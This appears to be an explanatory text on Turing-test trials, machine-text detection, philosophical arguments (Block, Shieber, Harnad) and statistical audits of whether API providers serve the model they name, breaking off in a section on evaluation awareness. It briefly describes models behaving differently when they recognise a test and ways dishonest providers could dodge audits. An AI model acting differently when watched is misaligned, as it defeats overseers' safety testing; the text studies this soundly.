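In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a test that compares a machine with a person through conversation alone. He began with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

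He also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% figure belongs only to this prediction, though later writers often treat it as the pass mark. According to the paper, the test itself compares how often the interrogator is wrong about the machine with how often the interrogator is wrong in the game between a man and a woman.

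The forecast gives an average judge five minutes, which limits both the judge's skill and the number of observations. The judge and the witness communicate only by typing. Turing excluded sight, touch and voice because he saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The judge may still ask about almost anything, including arithmetic. A machine that gave correct sums at once would be easy to spot, and in Turing's sample questions a witness asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about 30 seconds and then answers 105,621, which is too low by 100.

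For the same reason, failing the test proves little about thinking. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. An interrogator who identifies such a machine has found a difference between it and a person, but that difference may not affect whether the machine thinks.

### Jones and Bergen's trial

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several versions of the game. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2024) describes one in which each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes. Judges took real people for human 67% of the time and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for human 54% of the time. Their verdicts therefore responded to some difference between the two, even though the rate for GPT-4 alone is close to what guessing would produce.

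A judge who talks to one partner can also be too trusting or too suspicious in general. Turing's format with two witnesses removes this problem, because the judge has to choose one of them. If she cannot tell them apart, she will choose the machine half the time.

Jones and Bergen used that format in a trial they released in 2025 and published in a journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes. The final analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

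The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The three language models received a short prompt with instructions to convince the judge that they were human and background such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also given a persona, with instructions to write like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts. The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the machine as the human.

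| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA had the same role here as barium in Soddy's experiment with radium. The judges usually recognized it as a machine, so they could detect at least a large difference. But nearly a quarter of them chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over a real person, which suggests that many were not very good judges or were not trying very hard.

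Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if judges chose it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%. A pass is therefore a null result, and its strength depends on the number of games. Students chose LLaMa with the persona in 49 of 108 games. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so students might be able to pick out the human up to 64% of the time.

Judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human 73% of the time. If they could find no difference between it and the human witnesses, they would have chosen it about half the time. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of these games, so the judges were detecting a real difference but mistaking the machine's traits for human ones. The model therefore passed as a person without being indistinguishable from the human witnesses.

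The figures also show how much the result depends on the pass mark. Judges correctly identified GPT-4.5 without the persona in 64% of games, which is low enough to meet Turing's forecast but clearly higher than they would be expected to achieve by guessing.

### More time, other judges, other channels

A longer conversation gives the judge more evidence. Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 205 people from Prolific, in which all 396 games lasted 15 minutes and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. GPT-5 and LLaMa were given the persona prompt. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

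GPT-5 had not played the shorter game, so only LLaMa and ELIZA can be compared directly. Among judges from Prolific, the rate for LLaMa fell from 65% in the shorter game to 56% in the longer one, and the rate for ELIZA fell from 27% to 17%. The extra time may have helped judges somewhat, though differences of this size could also be partly due to chance. Judges who faced LLaMa still did not pick the human more often than the machine.

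Other researchers obtained very different rates with other settings. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tried the same model in two tests. It passed the simple one, in which a judge chatted with one partner for two minutes. It failed the stricter one, in which the judge talked to a human and a machine for five minutes, after a quiz that screened out inattentive people, and both the judge and the human witness earned a bonus if the judge was right. Because several settings changed at once, the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

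Rahimov and colleagues also describe a three-party test with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, and ten seven-minute tests, in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. These results are compatible with those of Jones and Bergen because the models were older than GPT-4.5 and the experiments used different prompts and judges.

A Finnish experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested whether using a language with fewer speakers would make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 incorrect ones, and were undecided in the other three. The researchers counted this as a pass. But when the undecided games are excluded, the 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 34% to 69%, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial ability to spot the machine.

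Switching from typed to spoken conversation made a larger difference. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test in which listeners judged GPT-4o to be human in 26% of its spoken English conversations and the best of the other systems in 38%, compared with 87% for human speakers. Turing specified typed answers so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator.

Researchers can test a different judge on the same conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave computer programs 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute trial. The original judges had judged 54.6% of these pairs correctly. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, got 77.9% right, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, got 89.4% right. So the transcripts contained evidence that the human judges did not use.

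The two programs had different weaknesses. The persona reduced Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59% but had little effect on GPTZero. Against ELIZA, Claude was always right, but GPTZero was right only 59% of the time because ELIZA's wording is nothing like a modern language model's. Hager and colleagues caution that the best judges are newer than the models they judged, so they may have seen similar text in training. These judges might do worse against current models.

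### Practised readers

People can become better judges too. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave nine people the same 60 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o generated the other half from the title, subtitle and approximate length of each real article. Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing, and five often used them for it.

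| | Unpractised readers | Practised readers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine articles called machine-written | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles called machine-written | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The difference between the first two rows is the reader's advantage, as the term is used for tests of random numbers. It was 5 percentage points for the unpractised readers and nearly 89 for the practised ones, but the unpractised readers were almost as confident.

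The unpractised readers took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of machine writing. The practised readers knew which words GPT-4o overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than it does. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. They judged five sets of 60 articles, including some that the researchers had altered to hide their origin, and their majority verdict was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

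Practice did not enable every reader to recognize a new model's writing. One of the five recognized 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-Pro, because this reader took informal writing as a sign of a human author. When the researchers told o1-Pro to write more like a person, the same reader recognized none of its articles.

These results seem to conflict with Jones and Bergen's trial, in which neither frequent use of chatbots nor knowledge of language models consistently improved accuracy. Their earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), had found that judges who knew more about language models or had played more games did better. One possible explanation is that asking a chatbot questions is not the same practice as editing its prose every day. The material also differed, and an article of several hundred words gives a reader many more chances to notice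 patterns in a model's writing than four short messages in slang. Nine readers are too few to show how common the skill is, but the study does establish that the articles were distinguishable, even though four attentive people could hardly distinguish them.

### Can better imitation defeat every detector?

As models improve, the signs that practised readers rely on may disappear. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. Suppose a detector receives one machine text and one human text, and has to say which is which. If TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, its chance of being right is at most

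½ + TV − TV²/2.

When TV is 0.1, the limit is 59.5%, and when TV is 0 it is 50%. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that the distance shrinks as language models become more advanced, so they expected reliable detection to become harder. (A watermark can keep the distance large for anyone who has the key.)

The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum distance from a detector's accuracy. GPTZero judged 89.4% of the pairs from the three-party trial correctly, which is possible only if the average distance between the human and machine sides of the conversations was at least about 0.54. The human judges' accuracy of 54.6% requires a distance of only about 0.05.

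Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the distance depends on how much text the detector has. They proved that if human and machine writing differ at all, enough samples make reliable detection possible.

A simple example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a certain turn of phrase occurs in 50% of sentences written by people and 60% of sentences written by a machine, and sentences are independent.

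1. For a single sentence, TV is 0.1, so the best detector is right at most 59.5% of the time.
2. Counting the phrase in 200 sentences is like tossing a coin 200 times to find out whether its chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.6. The distance between the possible counts is about 0.85.
3. With TV at 0.85, the formula allows a detector to be right up to about 99% of the time.

The first theorem sets a limit on what anyone can learn from a given amount of text, and the second describes what happens as the amount grows. A company that wants to know whether an account belongs to a chatbot can collect thousands of its messages, but a teacher with one essay cannot get a thousand more by the same author. The limit may therefore prevent her from telling whether a chatbot wrote it.

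The second theorem also has conditions. The difference between human and machine writing has to persist from sample to sample, and if both had exactly the same probability distribution, no amount of text would help. Both results concern the best possible detector, and real judges may not make full use of the additional text. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found no significant overall effect of length when people tried to distinguish real online discussions from generated ones. Accuracy was close to chance for the longest threads, perhaps because readers lost concentration. Hager and colleagues found no simple effect of length either.

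### Block's lookup machine

Suppose an ideal judge with unlimited time could not tell a machine's conversation from a person's. Would the machine then have what the person has, such as intelligence or understanding?

If a machine has a finite number of states, like the turnstile discussed earlier, a digital computer with enough speed and storage can mimic it by calculating each of its responses from a table. Turing noted that an interrogator could not tell the two apart. So machines that give the same replies may work quite differently inside, though this leaves open whether that difference matters for intelligence.

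The American philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that they do. He imagined a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing. The machine stores this enormous list and works as follows:

1. The judge types a message, A.
2. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A, and types the next line, B.
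3. The judge types C. The machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C, and types the line after that.
4. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

Every reply is sensible because a person chose it in advance. But the machine only searches a list, and Block said it has the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, a machine can converse like an intelligent person without being intelligent, and intelligence depends partly on how the replies are produced.

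One could reply that the conversation does show intelligence, namely the programmers'. Block agreed. But their intelligence doesn't make the machine intelligent, just as a telephone isn't intelligent because an intelligent person talks through it.

### Shieber's argument from size

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended the test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepted that it is logically possible for a machine to pass by looking up its replies in a list, so passing does not strictly imply intelligence. But he argued that passing can still be overwhelming evidence of intelligence, because a long enough conversation would require a list too large to exist.

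The list grows quickly with the length of the conversation. Ordinary English carries about one bit per character, so each additional character roughly doubles the number of likely messages. If the judge types four messages of 75 characters, there are about 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, or 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a machine that could store one reply on every atom would have an answer ready for fewer than one in a billion of these conversations, so a judge who chose her own questions would almost certainly catch it.

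An engineer's tests of the turnstile meant little unless she could assume a limit on the number of its states. Shieber takes such a limit from physics. The longer the conversation, the more certain we can be that a machine that passes works out its replies from something much more compact than a list.

Block had anticipated the complaint that his machine is too big to build. He answered that he was asking what intelligence is, and for that purpose an impossible machine is as good an example as a possible one. Shieber was asking what people may conclude when a machine in this universe passes the test, so both can be right.

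The models in Jones and Bergen's trial were too small to be Block's machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. Even with only one bit for each reply, a list of that size would cover about 43 characters of typing by the judge, barely enough for one short question.

This does not establish that LLaMa has what a person has. Shieber's argument eliminates one way of producing good conversation without intelligence, and someone who thinks intelligence takes more than a compact method will want to know what the method is. The judges' verdicts in the trial are also better evidence about style than about intelligence. GPT-4.5 was the same model with and without the persona, with the same knowledge and reasoning ability, but a few instructions about style doubled the rate at which judges chose it, from 36% to 73%. The judges mostly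 made small talk, and they explained their verdicts much more often by how a witness wrote than by what it knew or how well it reasoned.

### Harnad's ladder

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that Turing had the right idea but had set too narrow an examination. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2000), he arranged stricter tests in a series:

| Level | What must be indistinguishable from a person |
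|---|---|
| T2 | Everything the candidate can do in written words |
| T3 | Everything it can do with words and a body, such as recognising and handling objects |
| T4 | The same, and also how it works inside, down to the equivalent of nerve cells |
| T5 | Every physical detail, down to the molecules |

Each test includes the ones before it. The spoken test that GPT-4o failed goes a little beyond T2. T3 would require a robot that can find the red cup it has been talking about and pass it to someone.

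Harnad meant that a candidate should keep up the performance for a lifetime, as a pen-pal might, so a pass after five or fifteen minutes falls far short even of T2. He also doubted that a machine that had only dealt with words could connect them to the things they stand for, and he suspected that a machine would need the abilities of T3 to pass T2 in full.

Harnad considered T3 the right level for a science of the mind. People do not inspect their friends' brains before deciding that they can think, so demanding T4 of a robot would hold it to a higher standard. T4 might also reject a machine for lacking some feature of the brain that has nothing to do with thinking. Block's example supports looking inside, since the easiest way to expose a lookup machine is to open it and find the list. Someone can accept both points by opening the machine to rule out particular tricks, without requiring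 everything inside to match a brain.

Harnad did not claim that any of these tests proves the presence of a mind. A T5 candidate would match a person in every physical respect, but he thought that only the candidate itself could know whether it feels anything.

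## Whether two language models are the same model

Companies sell access to language models through an *API*, an interface that lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive a reply. The customer chooses and pays for a model by name but sees only the replies. The company that runs the model, the *provider*, is not always the one that made it. Anyone may download Meta's Llama models, and several providers compete to run them for customers.

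A language model consists of numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts. The weights of Llama-3.1-405B take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 200 at 4 bits, so a provider can save money by rounding them (*quantization*). A provider may also remove some weights (*pruning*), train the model further (*fine-tuning*), add hidden instructions to every prompt (a *system prompt*), or send some requests to a cheaper model.

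### Three meanings of "the same model"

Someone who says that two services run the same model could mean any of three things:

- *Same weights.* Both services use exactly the same numbers.
- *Same distribution of replies.* For every prompt, both services give each possible reply with the same probability.
- *Same usefulness.* Both services do the customer's work equally well.

Two services with the same weights can have different distributions of replies, because a system prompt changes the replies. Two services can also have the same distribution but different weights, because reordering the units inside a network and moving their connections with them changes the list of weights but not the output. Services with different distributions can still be equally useful if they solve the same number of problems in different words.

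A customer who only sends prompts and reads replies cannot tell apart two services that have the same distribution of replies to every prompt. But she also cannot verify that the distributions are the same, because she cannot try every possible prompt and sees only a sample of the possible replies to each one she tries.

### Why the same weights give different replies

Each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a reply is a random draw. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the provider's software draws that token with probability

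P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

T is a setting called the *temperature*. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

Even at a temperature of 0, the same weights can give different replies to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a server, the order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then be different. In an experiment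 the paper cites, a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and gave 80 different replies.

So two different replies to one prompt do not show that two services run different models. The customer has to compare distributions.

### Benchmark scores

The simplest comparison is to give both services the same questions and count the correct answers. This measures usefulness directly, at least for questions of that kind.

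*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out weaknesses in using benchmarks to test whether two models' output distributions are equal. Auditors usually run benchmarks at temperature 0, which checks only each model's most likely token at each step, although customers often have the model sample tokens at random. Many benchmarks also ask for short answers, whereas customers want programs, summaries and conversations.

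A score also counts each reply only as right or wrong. Gao and colleagues compared one provider's Llama-3.1 8B with a 4-bit version of the same model on a set of programming problems. Each solved fewer than 10%, but the provider's model wrote incorrect programs and the 4-bit version wrote nonsense full of exclamation marks.

### Comparing samples of replies

Gao and colleagues instead compare the replies themselves. They treat the problem as a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two collections of data could have come from the same distribution. It works as follows:

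1. Send the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference, such as a copy of the model with the weights its maker released.
2. For any two replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Average this count over pairs from the reference, over pairs from the service, and over mixed pairs. The distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
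4. Find out how large the distance usually is when both samples come from the reference. Report a difference if the actual distance is larger than 95% of those.

The count in the second step is a simple example of a *string kernel*, a measure of how similar two pieces of text are. This count can miss differences completely. Suppose one model answers "red apple" or "green pear" with equal probability, and another answers "red pear" or "green apple" with equal probability. Two replies from the same model share either both words or neither, so they share one word on average. A reply from the first model and one from the second always share one word. The distance between the models is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, although they never give the same reply.

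Gao and colleagues also tried stricter measures that would detect any difference given enough samples, such as counting only replies that match completely. These did worse with small samples, because long replies rarely match completely, even when they come from the same model.

To measure the test's power, or how often it detects a real change, the researchers altered five models in known ways, mainly by quantization and by adding a watermark. With about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts, the median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower for a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, so training on one subject had changed the model's replies on others.

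In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints*, each one provider's service for one model, covering nine providers and four Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Some differed as much as a completely different model would have. The audit is too old to show what those providers sell today, but it established that the problem was real. The 20 endpoints that passed are weaker evidence, because the test compared characters instead of tokens, which reduces its power, and accepted an endpoint that matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version.

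### Naming a random number

A newer method, described in *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), needs only one word per reply. The tester asks a language model for something like a random number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own bias. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47.

Bruckner put ten such requests, each in four languages, to 165 models. He compared the distributions of answers and looked for a cut-off to decide whether two samples came from the same model. At the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of error, he would reject 7.3% of true matches and accept 7.3% of false ones. Collecting the data cost less than $35.

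For 31 of the models, more than one provider gave enough answers to compare, which produced 34 pairs of endpoints that should have matched. Ten of these pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was as close to an openly available Qwen model as two samples from one model usually are. He presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. He compared every pair among 165 models, so a few close matches between different models would not be surprising. Forty questions about numbers, colours and animals also leave most of a model's behaviour unexamined.

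Bruckner argues that a provider could not cheat by imitating a model's answers, because matching the model's distributions on arbitrary everyday prompts would amount to running that model. This is nearly true by definition if "the same model" means the same distribution. But the provider could match those distributions using different weights, and a model with a hidden fault could match them on everyday prompts and still misbehave on a rare one.

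### Using a local copy

An auditor who can run the named model can also check how likely that model would be to write each reply. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the auditor sends each prompt once to the provider and 100 times to her own copy. She scores every reply by how highly her copy ranks its tokens among the likely next tokens, then finds where the provider's score falls among the scores of her own 100 replies.

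If the models are the same, the provider's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. If they bunch towards one end, for example because the provider's model often produces tokens to which the copy assigns low probability, the test reports a difference.

Zhu and colleagues considered a provider who sends only some requests to an altered model. They calculated a test's power for every share of requests sent to that model, from none to all, and took the average. Since the false alarm rate was 5%, a test that could not detect the altered model at all would score about 0.05.

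| Alteration | Rank test | String test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

For the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, a null result from the rank test is almost no evidence that two models are the same. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, with scores of about 0.86 to 0.90.

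The rank test has another advantage. It uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once, so a dishonest provider will find it hard to recognise the audit and send those requests to the real model. (A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test itself, which is a separate problem.)

Honest providers cause difficulties too, because they choose different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeating words, often without telling anyone. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore count a service as honest if it runs the named model in any of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups. Their test has three steps:

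1. Measure how surprising each reply is to the local copy, compared with what the copy would expect of its own replies, in standard deviations.
2. Choose the temperature at which these scores average roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, which tend to shift all the replies together.
3. Count the replies that still score above 3, and report a difference if there are more than the legitimate set-ups would normally produce.

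If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one honest reply in 740 would score above 3. The legitimate set-ups produced more, so Mei and colleagues had to allow between 5 and 8 such replies in 200.

When 10% of the replies came from a cheaper model, 200 requests gave the test a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. For each of 26 ordinary endpoints, it wrongly reported a difference in at most 6.9% of audits. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the rank test and the string test to tolerate the same set-ups, both had a power of zero in the main comparisons. This is consistent with the earlier results, because here 90% of the replies were genuine and the tests had to tolerate many more differences. A pass from either test is therefore very weak evidence that this kind of cheating is absent. *API-TAIL* also performed poorly when the substitute was the previous release of the same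 Qwen model on the developer's own platform, where its power for long replies never exceeded 7%.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Along with the text, some providers return the 5 to 20 most likely candidates for each token and the logarithms of their probabilities. These show much of the distribution the software drew from, rather than only the token it drew.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to check whether a service has changed. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat this N times on two occasions. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i on the first and second occasion, and n is the number of different tokens listed, the statistic is

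S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.60 and −3.00 the first time and −0.53, −1.52 and −3.04 the second. The gaps are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.04, so S is 0.05. (If a token is missing from one list, they give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.)

Log-probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, because of the rounding described earlier. To find out whether 0.05 is more than the usual variation, Chauvin and colleagues use a *permutation test*:

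1. Put all 2N lists together.
2. Divide them at random into two groups of N and calculate S again.
3. Repeat this many times. The *p-value* is the share of these random divisions for which S is at least as large as the original value.

If the service has not changed, it makes no difference which occasion a list came from, and the original division should look like any other. With N = 10, the lists can be divided in 184,756 ways. If only 1% of random divisions give 0.05 or more, a change is a better explanation than chance.

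### One set of altered models, three tests

These methods are hard to compare when each research team tests them on different models. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this problem by running three tests on the same 290 altered models, 58 versions of each of five originals. They altered the models by fine-tuning, by a lighter kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, by pruning, and by adding random noise to the weights. The changes ranged from tiny to severe.

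They compared each altered model with its original 1,000 times, and each original with itself 1,000 times. They summarised the results with the *AUC*, the probability that a comparison with an altered model produces a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The costs in the table are for taking one sample an hour, where a sample is one reply to each of the test's prompts. A full test compares 10 samples with 10 others.

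| Test | AUC | 95% interval | Tokens per full test (sent and received) | Cost per year of one sample an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | 220,000 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | 49,000 | $146 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | 48 | $0.14 |

The intervals for log-probabilities and the benchmark overlap, so the overall figures do not clearly show that either is better at detecting changes. The difference in cost is much clearer. An earlier project monitored five models with benchmarks four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

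The benchmark did surprisingly well compared with model equality testing, considering that it records only whether each answer is right or wrong. But it used 1,000 replies from each model, while the string test used 250, and it ran at a low temperature, which reduces random variation.

The gap between the tests was largest for pruning. Chauvin and colleagues measured what fraction of the weights they had to remove before each test reliably reached an AUC of 0.9. The fraction was half for the string test, one in 16 for the benchmark test, and at most one in 1,024 for the log-probability test. For pruning, the log-probability test was therefore at least 512 times as sensitive as the string test.

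All three tests had trouble detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest of the five models, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 steps of LoRA moved them about as far as a single ordinary step. But when Zhu and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate 100 times as high, which makes each step larger, their rank test detected the change early in training.

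Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which they had no way to confirm. Two of the providers they had asked about earlier suspected changes did not reply, and two others declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly.

To avoid false alarms, they also used a much stricter rule here than in the laboratory. S had to exceed 1, meaning that the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and it had to be far above its usual value for that endpoint. The method's ability to detect a single step of fine-tuning therefore does not show that the endpoints where they found no change stayed the same.

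The method works only where providers supply log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach supplied them.

### Sharing the random numbers

A cooperative provider can make the comparison much more precise. The software uses random numbers to draw tokens, and a seed determines those numbers, as it did for RANDU. If the provider reveals the seed, an auditor with a copy of the model can repeat the draws. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of the tokens then match exactly, and that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999). An auditor can do something similar without the provider's help by requesting replies at a temperature of 0, which involves no random draws.

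The provider can also send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. With this record, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization. But the record proves less about where a reply came from, because a provider could produce the reply some other way, run it through the named model afterwards, and send a genuine record of that run.

### What it means to pass

Some customers buy access from unofficial resellers, often because the model's maker does not sell to their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such resellers in the methods of 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by its answers to a set of questions.

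Zhang and colleagues also used model equality testing, and first tried it on services they had set up themselves, some honest and some with a substitute model. It missed 18.67% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the honest services. An honest service is therefore about five times as likely to pass as one with a substitute (0.953/0.187). If the two were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability that the service is honest to about 84%. These were large substitutions, such as a small open model in place of GPT-5, and a pass would be weaker evidence against smaller ones.

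A pass also applies only to the prompts in the test. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three resellers on mathematics competition problems but failed at all three on harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues say that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the real model. They also warn that resellers can switch models at any time, so an endpoint that passes this week may fail the next.

The same endpoints show why the three meanings need separate tests. Their fingerprints matched the real Gemini-2.5-flash, but they answered only about 37% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers run the real model but save money by cutting the number of tokens it can use to reason before answering. If so, the endpoints have the same weights as Google's service but are much less useful.

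Different models can also get nearly the same score on a test. A model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of a small Qwen model. When Zhang and colleagues tested that Qwen model directly, it scored 43% on a set of difficult science questions, and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 45%. On competition mathematics, the scores were 3% and 14%. A customer who checked only the science questions would have thought the two models about equally good.

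### Which differences to ignore

Some detectable differences matter to almost no one. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on one provider's service, the string test found a difference every time, because the provider left out the space at the start of each reply. After they put the space back, the test found a difference only 21% of the time. One of Chauvin's 37 suspected changes also seems to have been superficial, since the tokens' names changed but their probabilities did not.

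Other differences matter only to some customers. Someone who asks for recipes can ignore a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, or a slightly different penalty for repeated words, but a scientist who wants others to be able to repeat her experiment may not be able to ignore either. Chauvin and colleagues think that providers should disclose any systematic change for this reason. Even a better model can be a problem. One reseller's Gemini-2.0-flash had the fingerprint of the newer Gemini-2.5-flash, which might please a customer but would mislead anyone who published results under the older model's name.

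Tolerating more differences makes a test less powerful. Karvonen and colleagues found that accepting replies from two types of chip instead of one made it harder to notice that a provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

The size of a difference in replies is also a poor guide to its effect on usefulness. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of services with the gap in their scores on programming problems, and the distance accounted for only 39% of the variation in the gap. A customer who cares about usefulness needs an equivalence margin for her own task. Suppose she uses a model to sort emails, two services are each right 90% of the time, and she would ignore a difference of two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of showing that the services are equivalent, she would need to test each one on about 3,900 emails. Few people would run a test that large every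 hour. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their test often, because it is cheap, and using a more thorough one when the first detects a change.

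## What equal test results show about two AI systems

Suppose a company replaces an AI model that has passed its safety tests and behaved well through two years of ordinary use. The new model gets the same results on the same tests. Those tests cover only some of the conversations people will have with it, so the results don't settle whether the company can call the new model trustworthy too, meaning that it will behave safely in use, including when nobody is checking.

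Even much simpler machines can get equal scores and still differ greatly. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a comparison of programs that make simulated robots walk. Some programs had learned to use the robot's sensors, while another ignored them and repeated a fixed rhythm. The fixed rhythm was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the learned programs got much worse, but the fixed rhythm kept working.

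An examiner can find a difference like that by changing the test. This is harder with language models, because a model may react to signs that someone is testing it, and the inputs that lead to harm may be rare in tests but common in use. Three preprints from 2026 (papers released before peer review) try to prove how much equal results can show under these conditions.

### Tests that a model can recognise

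A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it behaves differently because of signs that it is being tested. It does not have to understand what a test is. Many safety tests share a format, and training could link that format to cautious replies.

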